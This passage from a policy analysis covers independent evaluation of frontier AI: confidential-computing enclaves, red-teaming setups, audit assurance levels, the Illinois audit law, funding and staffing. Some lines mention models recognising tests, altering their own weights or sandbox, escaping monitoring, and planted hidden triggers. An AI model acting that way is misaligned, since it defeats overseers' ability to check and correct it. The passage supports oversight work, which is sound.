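GPU enclaves have removed most of the delay. Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5%, but the figure comes from Nvidia, and they did not measure it in the Gemini pilots. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work on one machine with and without the protection. The protection reduced the newer B200 chip's throughput by 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with standard settings. A 3% reduction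 adds about seven hours to a ten-day test, while a 40% reduction adds almost a week, which is too long for an evaluator with a short window. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in low figures, but they also published the high ones.

Large models are a harder problem because they must be split across many chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 H100s, for its weights alone. The chips must constantly exchange data over encrypted connections, and the timing of that traffic could reveal something about the model's design. Asad and Grunseid found that the overhead of encryption rises with the share of time that chips spend exchanging data. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next goal.

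They also argue that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the hardware does. The 2024 timings support this for a tiny public model. In the Gemini pilot, however, replacing proprietary code was also a serious obstacle, and it affected how far AVERI could verify the result.

### Rooms, interfaces and proofs

Evaluators can avoid much of this work by working in a room on the developer's premises, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did at OpenAI. They can then study a model of any size, and its internals if the developer agrees. But the developer owns the computers and could record every question they ask.

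A dedicated interface run by the developer is cheaper and requires no travel, but it has the same weakness. Developers can promise to keep no logs, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. A contract and a promise not to keep logs may still be enough for questions that are neither dangerous nor expensive to replace.

A neutral third party could receive both the model and the questions. *TRUCE* (2024) compares this with an enclave and points out that both sides must trust the third party to keep their secrets. A government can also run the tests itself, as NIST (2026) does in its programme of blind tests. The programme's first tasks involve image analysis, so they are weak evidence of whether developers would submit their most valuable language models.

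Cryptographic proofs rely on mathematics instead of trust in a chip manufacturer. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing all the numbers it used. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use such proofs to show that a model with fixed, hidden weights achieved a stated score. The developer cannot invent the score or secretly change the weights halfway through, but it runs the test itself, so it sees every question. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

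| Method | Who could read the questions | Largest practical model | Open-ended red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room at the developer | Developer | Any | Yes |
| Developer's interface | Developer, unless it keeps no logs | Any | Yes, mostly through prompts |
| Neutral third party | Third party | Whatever its computers can run | Yes |
| Secure enclave | Only the evaluator, if the hardware and checks are sound | One GPU in the pilots | Possible, but not yet piloted |
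| Zero-knowledge proof | Developer | Limited by slow computation | No, only a fixed test |

### Red-teaming in a sealed machine

All the pilots in the table above used fixed tests, but the hardware also allows interactive testing. A red-teamer could send prompts to a model in an enclave through an encrypted connection and adapt each prompt to the last answer. Running new programs would be slower, because both sides have to approve the code. If each review took 27 minutes, as in 2024, a team that wrote 20 attack programs would need nine hours of meetings.

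Developers may object more to being unable to see what the red team is doing. Anthropic's new rules for outside hacking tests, for example, require continuous monitoring. A monitor inside the enclave could end a dangerous run and notify the developer only that it had done so. After a serious alarm, though, the developer would have good reason to demand the transcript, so the two sides should agree beforehand on when the developer may see transcripts.

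Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also confine a dangerous model, since the machine would stop if the model altered its own weights or sandbox. This would not have prevented the incidents in Irregular's tests, because the internet connection was already open.

Secrecy is also less useful when the aim is to repair safeguards, because the red team eventually has to show the developer how it got past them. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its experts work closely with developers for this purpose. Anthropic once said it could have helped the evaluator now called METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information, without learning how they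 test. Their answer is persuasive for a question bank that an institute wants to reuse for years, but less so for a jailbreak that the developer must fix quickly.

Enclaves might be most valuable for white-box tests. An evaluator's program could examine activations for signs that a model recognises a test and release only a summary, so the activations would never leave the machine. None of the pilot reports describes this, and a researcher who does not yet know what to look for would need more than a summary.

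### Test software that others can rerun

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source test software, lets an evaluator write a test as a program that specifies the questions, prompts, tools and scoring. Another team can run the same program on the same model and compare the logs. Long agent logs are hard to read, so UK AISI has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

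Sharing software can also spread mistakes, because teams that use the same faulty program may get matching scores that look like confirmation. At least one team should therefore score a sample of the answers independently.

Anyone can download Inspect, but it does not give them access to an unreleased model. Inspect could make enclave access easier to arrange, because a developer's reviewers can study the public software once and then concentrate on the code written for each test. The team behind the 2024 pilot lists Inspect among the tools that could work in its system.

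A test can be repeatable even if its questions are secret. The British institute could publish its test program and a fingerprint of its question file, then give the file privately to Singapore's institute. Singapore's institute could use the fingerprint to confirm that it had the same questions, then rerun the test if the developer let it use the same model.

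## Standards, auditors and money for independent evaluation

Sealed hardware can keep an evaluator's questions secret, but someone still has to choose the evaluator, pay for the work and settle disputes about access. So far the developer has usually done all of this. In 2026 researchers, companies and American states proposed more permanent systems. The proposals differ mainly in how much control developers would keep.

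### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan, in which outside experts would use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants check a company's books. Brundage works at AVERI, the non-profit evaluator that took part in Google's enclave pilot, and some of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain work from the plan, but their staff also know where current tests fall short.

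The plan grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how much readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion, whether favourable or not.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several model versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
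| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | That the sampled parts are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All model internals, training data, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
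| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and physical tests of hardware | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. If a company claims that its model cannot help with new kinds of cyberattack, an AAL-1 auditor might test the model for three weeks and report finding no such ability. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the company followed its release rules. An AAL-3 auditor would look for more capable models that the company had not disclosed, and an AAL-4 audit should succeed even if the company faked its records.

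Auditors can find undisclosed models by tracking how a company uses its chips. If a company has 100,000 chips, it has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 2.7 million, the missing 300,000 are equivalent to 10,000 chips running all month. The auditor then has to find out whether those chips were idle or trained a secret model.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level in current practice and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. With prompt investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure of both dates.

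The embedded evaluations that began later in 2026 go beyond AAL-1 in some respects. METR's team at Anthropic has the internal tools and staff contact that AAL-2 requires, and will meet that level in most respects if it stays for months. The team does not reach AAL-3 because it cannot see the models' architecture. Transluce can read internal transcripts at OpenAI, but its six weeks of access are short for AAL-2.

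Even a correct audit can mislead people who take one part of a company for the whole. An auditor may rightly conclude that a company's chatbot has strong safeguards, but the company may also run an internal model with wider permissions that the auditor never saw, or loosen the chatbot's filters a week later. A program may get the chatbot to do a harmful job by splitting it into innocent-looking steps. A thief may copy the weights from a poorly guarded server and run them without filters. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, computers and decision-making together.

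### Who controls the assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has a more modest proposal for outside assessments "where appropriate", to complement the internal teams that assess a model's capabilities and its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI published its own guidance in May 2026. According to Spoiled Lunch's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the guidance covers how to assess capabilities, safeguards and the validity of tests.

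Developers know which updates are trivial, and evaluators are scarce, so letting developers decide when an assessment is appropriate has some merit. The drawback is that a developer with a serious weakness in its system has the strongest reason to avoid an assessment.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also rely on developers to invite evaluators, but would give the evaluators much more freedom inside the company. They recommend continuously assessing how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models pursue the aims it intended. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any information, and evaluators could take serious concerns to the board. As the practice matures, evaluators could also go to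 a government body if the company's own procedures failed.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers no longer choose their evaluators. One public or non-profit body would license and inspect independent verification organisations (IVOs), and a separately governed fund would assign them to companies. Before testing, the IVO would record its question, its methods and the evidence it needed. If the company objected to a request, it could offer an alternative, and an impartial arbitrator, which OpenAI's pilots lack, would make a binding decision.

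The plans also differ on what should happen if a company still refuses to release evidence, such as the logs of an important monitor. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor assume the worst unless the company had a good reason for refusing. Kalkar and colleagues would make "insufficient evidence" a formal result. That result is more accurate when nobody knows whether the monitor works, but it puts pressure on the company only if customers or regulators treat it as a failure.

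Kalkar and colleagues endorse a conflict-of-interest rule, published by Stosz and colleagues in 2025, that excludes anyone who owns shares in the company under evaluation or whose immediate family does. They add that an IVO should not sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates. That would prevent Goodfire, for example, from formally judging the training runs it helps OpenAI debug.

### Auditing a company or a particular use

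Kalkar and colleagues also disagree with the other plans about what to audit. They think most proposals focus too much on catastrophes and on the few companies that build frontier models. An employer, for example, may use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may justify an outside evaluation. The finding would apply only to that use of that version, so a later version would need a new assessment.

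This would serve the organisations that buy AI. A hospital deciding whether to use a chatbot to sort patients learns little from a report that the model cannot help build a weapon. But the hospital may be unable to supply the information an evaluator needs. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own automated system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide complete and timely answers. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want laws that require developers to share information with evaluators of products built on their models.

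Testing a hospital's chatbot would not reveal whether the AI agents its developer uses internally could escape monitoring, so auditors need to examine both uses. Each audit should produce a separate certificate, because customers could easily mistake approval of one use for approval of the company.

### The Illinois audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

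The fullest wording is in the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber had passed (the "engrossed" version). Law firms' summaries of the signed act match it on the main audit duties, though smaller details may have changed. The engrossed version covers developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

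The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor needs no licence, but must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that this rule is in the signed act. The engrossed bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partner such as Accenture could audit Anthropic.

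The law requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any important deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must provide all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

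Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each redaction. According to DLA Piper (2026), it must keep the unredacted report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

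The engrossed bill's redaction clause does not let anyone outside the company reverse a redaction. METR's agreement with Anthropic is better because METR can publicly dispute a redaction. An Illinois auditor may not be able to do that if the developer imposes strict confidentiality.

A larger weakness is that the company writes the framework. As under the White House accord, the auditor therefore mainly checks whether the company keeps its own promises. The framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, but those standards are still immature.

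### Other states and Congress

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate evaluators but do not require developers to hire them. The table's entries for California and Connecticut come from Kalkar and colleagues.

| Law | Who may do the work | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Any competent organisation without a financial interest in the developer | Yes, every year from 2028 |
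| California SB 813 | IVOs that show a state agency their expertise, independence and documented methods; they need its designation by 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors, who must register with the state by 2029 | No; the duty falls on auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five IVOs in a pilot | No |

Illinois audits could become more reliable if the state accepted California's designation as evidence of an auditor's competence. Developers in Illinois need auditors but have no official list to choose from. California will have such a list, although nobody has to hire the evaluators on it. Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer for verification by letting verified companies use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

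Two federal proposals would go further, but neither had become law as of October 2026. The "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act", released in June as a discussion draft, would require audits twice a year by IVOs that CAISI licenses. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would also require two assessments a year, by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. Both focus on catastrophic risk.

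The draft Great American Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A small non-profit might need some protection before it could accept the work, but complete immunity for carelessness would remove one reason to be thorough. A limit on damages would be better. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which could affect the Illinois audits. Illinois has its own way to avoid duplication, as its engrossed bill lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has recognised as at least equivalent, including on audits.

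### Who should pay

The Illinois system, in which the developer chooses and pays its auditor, is easy to start because it needs no new institution. The companies it covers can also afford the audit. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of it. But even if this year's fee is fixed, the auditor has a reason to please the developer because it wants next year's contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not receive a top rating from one agency could go to another.

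Suppose a company has weak safeguards, and each of four auditors would wrongly pass it 30% of the time. If someone else assigns the auditor, the company has a 30% chance of passing. If the company can find out how all four would judge it before hiring one, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, assuming their judgements are independent. Choosing the auditor can therefore give a company more influence over the result than paying the fee does.

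Philanthropy removes the need to please a paying developer. It suits early research and questions that no company would pay to have answered. Such support can grow quickly. METR received about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, though the figures are not directly comparable because commitments may take years to pay out. But donors can lose interest or favour certain risks, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient.

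Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. A pool weakens the link between what a company pays and how its own evaluation turns out. But if companies run the fund, they all have a reason to choose undemanding evaluators. A voluntary pool can also shrink. If five companies split a $10 million budget equally and one leaves, the others must each pay $2.5 million instead of $2 million, while the one that left still benefits from greater public trust in AI.

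Kalkar and colleagues would make the fee compulsory and exclude both companies and IVOs from governing the fund. They take the idea from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees American accounting firms and collects fees under federal law. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. They cite Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts, as a warning about voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million for six years into an irrevocable trust, but the board still depends on Meta for more.

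Publicly funded evaluators have no commercial reason to please developers, but they depend on politicians. Kalkar and colleagues warn of political shifts, budget restrictions and salary caps. Brundage and colleagues also argue that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and that leaving audits to them would concentrate power over AI. They favour private auditors under public supervision. Government and industry can also share the funding. The American environmental regulator and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and keeps its sponsors away from the committees that review research.

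For mandatory audits, a compulsory fund with assigned auditors is the best of these options, because developers pay for the audits without choosing their auditors. Philanthropy should continue to fund evaluators who want to examine something outside the official programme.

### How many evaluators the work would take

Charnock and colleagues note that the first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, involved one METR employee for three weeks. Continuous assessment of several companies would need far more people. A rough estimate can assume that six developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) would each need six people to study their internal agents and the aims of their models, the size of METR's current team at Anthropic. Four more could cover hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

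The total also depends on how long people stay and whether they must wait before joining a competitor:

| Rotation | Six people per company | Ten people per company |
|---|---|---|
| One year at a company, then three months away | 45 | 75 |
| Four months at a company, then six months away | 90 | 150 |

Longer stays reduce the number of people needed, but an evaluator who spends years with the same colleagues may stop questioning their assumptions.

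A system of 75 people would cost $30 million a year if each person cost $400,000 in salary and overheads. Computing would add about $10 million. This assumes that work at each of six companies, over 250 working days, would use computing at a tenth of the daily rate of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who used about $400,000 in free credits during six days at OpenAI. The $71 million committed to METR would pay for this system for less than two years, even if METR spent it on nothing else.

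The technology industry can afford $40 million a year, but finding 75 qualified people whom developers have not already hired may be harder. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Many evaluators and developers also belong to the same social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways, so a larger pool drawn from those circles might miss the same problems. Kalkar and colleagues recommend professional certificates and training for people with other skills, such as interviewing or knowledge of a particular industry. Neither the certificates nor the bodies to issue them exist yet.

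The estimate leaves out Chinese developers and all the organisations that use AI. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Evaluators could not examine them all, so lawmakers would have to limit mandatory evaluation to uses where an error could do serious or irreversible harm.

### Could audits become a ritual?

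Formal audits may also become a ritual in which companies produce the right documents and auditors certify them. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, acknowledge that accountants failed to prevent the scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and that auditors still struggle with conflicts of interest and focus too much on procedure. Readers often take a clean financial audit as proof that there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less. An AI company could similarly advertise a clean AAL-1 audit as proof that its models are safe.

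One reply is to audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues want such a body to re-examine a random sample of evaluations, along with the most important ones and any that attract credible complaints. If it checked only a random 10%, a careless auditor with three clients would have about a 73% chance (0.9³) of escaping notice in a given year. With six frontier developers, however, it could feasibly check every audit.

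The oversight body could also test auditors without warning. Forensic laboratories sometimes receive made-up samples mixed in with their real cases. The body could give an AI evaluator a model in which it had planted a hidden trigger. If the evaluator missed the trigger, the body would have reason to trust its other clean reports less. This would be more informative than checking certificates, though a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

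A second reply is to publish methods so that other researchers can find mistakes in them. Kalkar and colleagues want evidence that each test measures what it is meant to, as drug regulators require for laboratory procedures. Evaluators can keep their questions secret and still publish their scoring rules and error rates. They should also admit when no reliable method exists. At present, there is probably no reliable way to tell whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

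Finally, auditors can repeat their tests. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. An annual audit is too slow to catch such changes. An auditor who examined OpenAI in November 2025 and returned a year later would have missed the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking management practices once or twice a year, reviewing every major release or incident, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts they relied on changed.

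These measures are better at catching careless auditors than at correcting weak rules. If a developer's framework promises an inadequate test, even an excellent auditor can confirm every year that the company ran it. Illinois could reduce this problem by requiring auditors to rerun a sample of the company's tests, as auditors do at AAL-2, and to judge whether the tests could detect the risks they are meant to measure.
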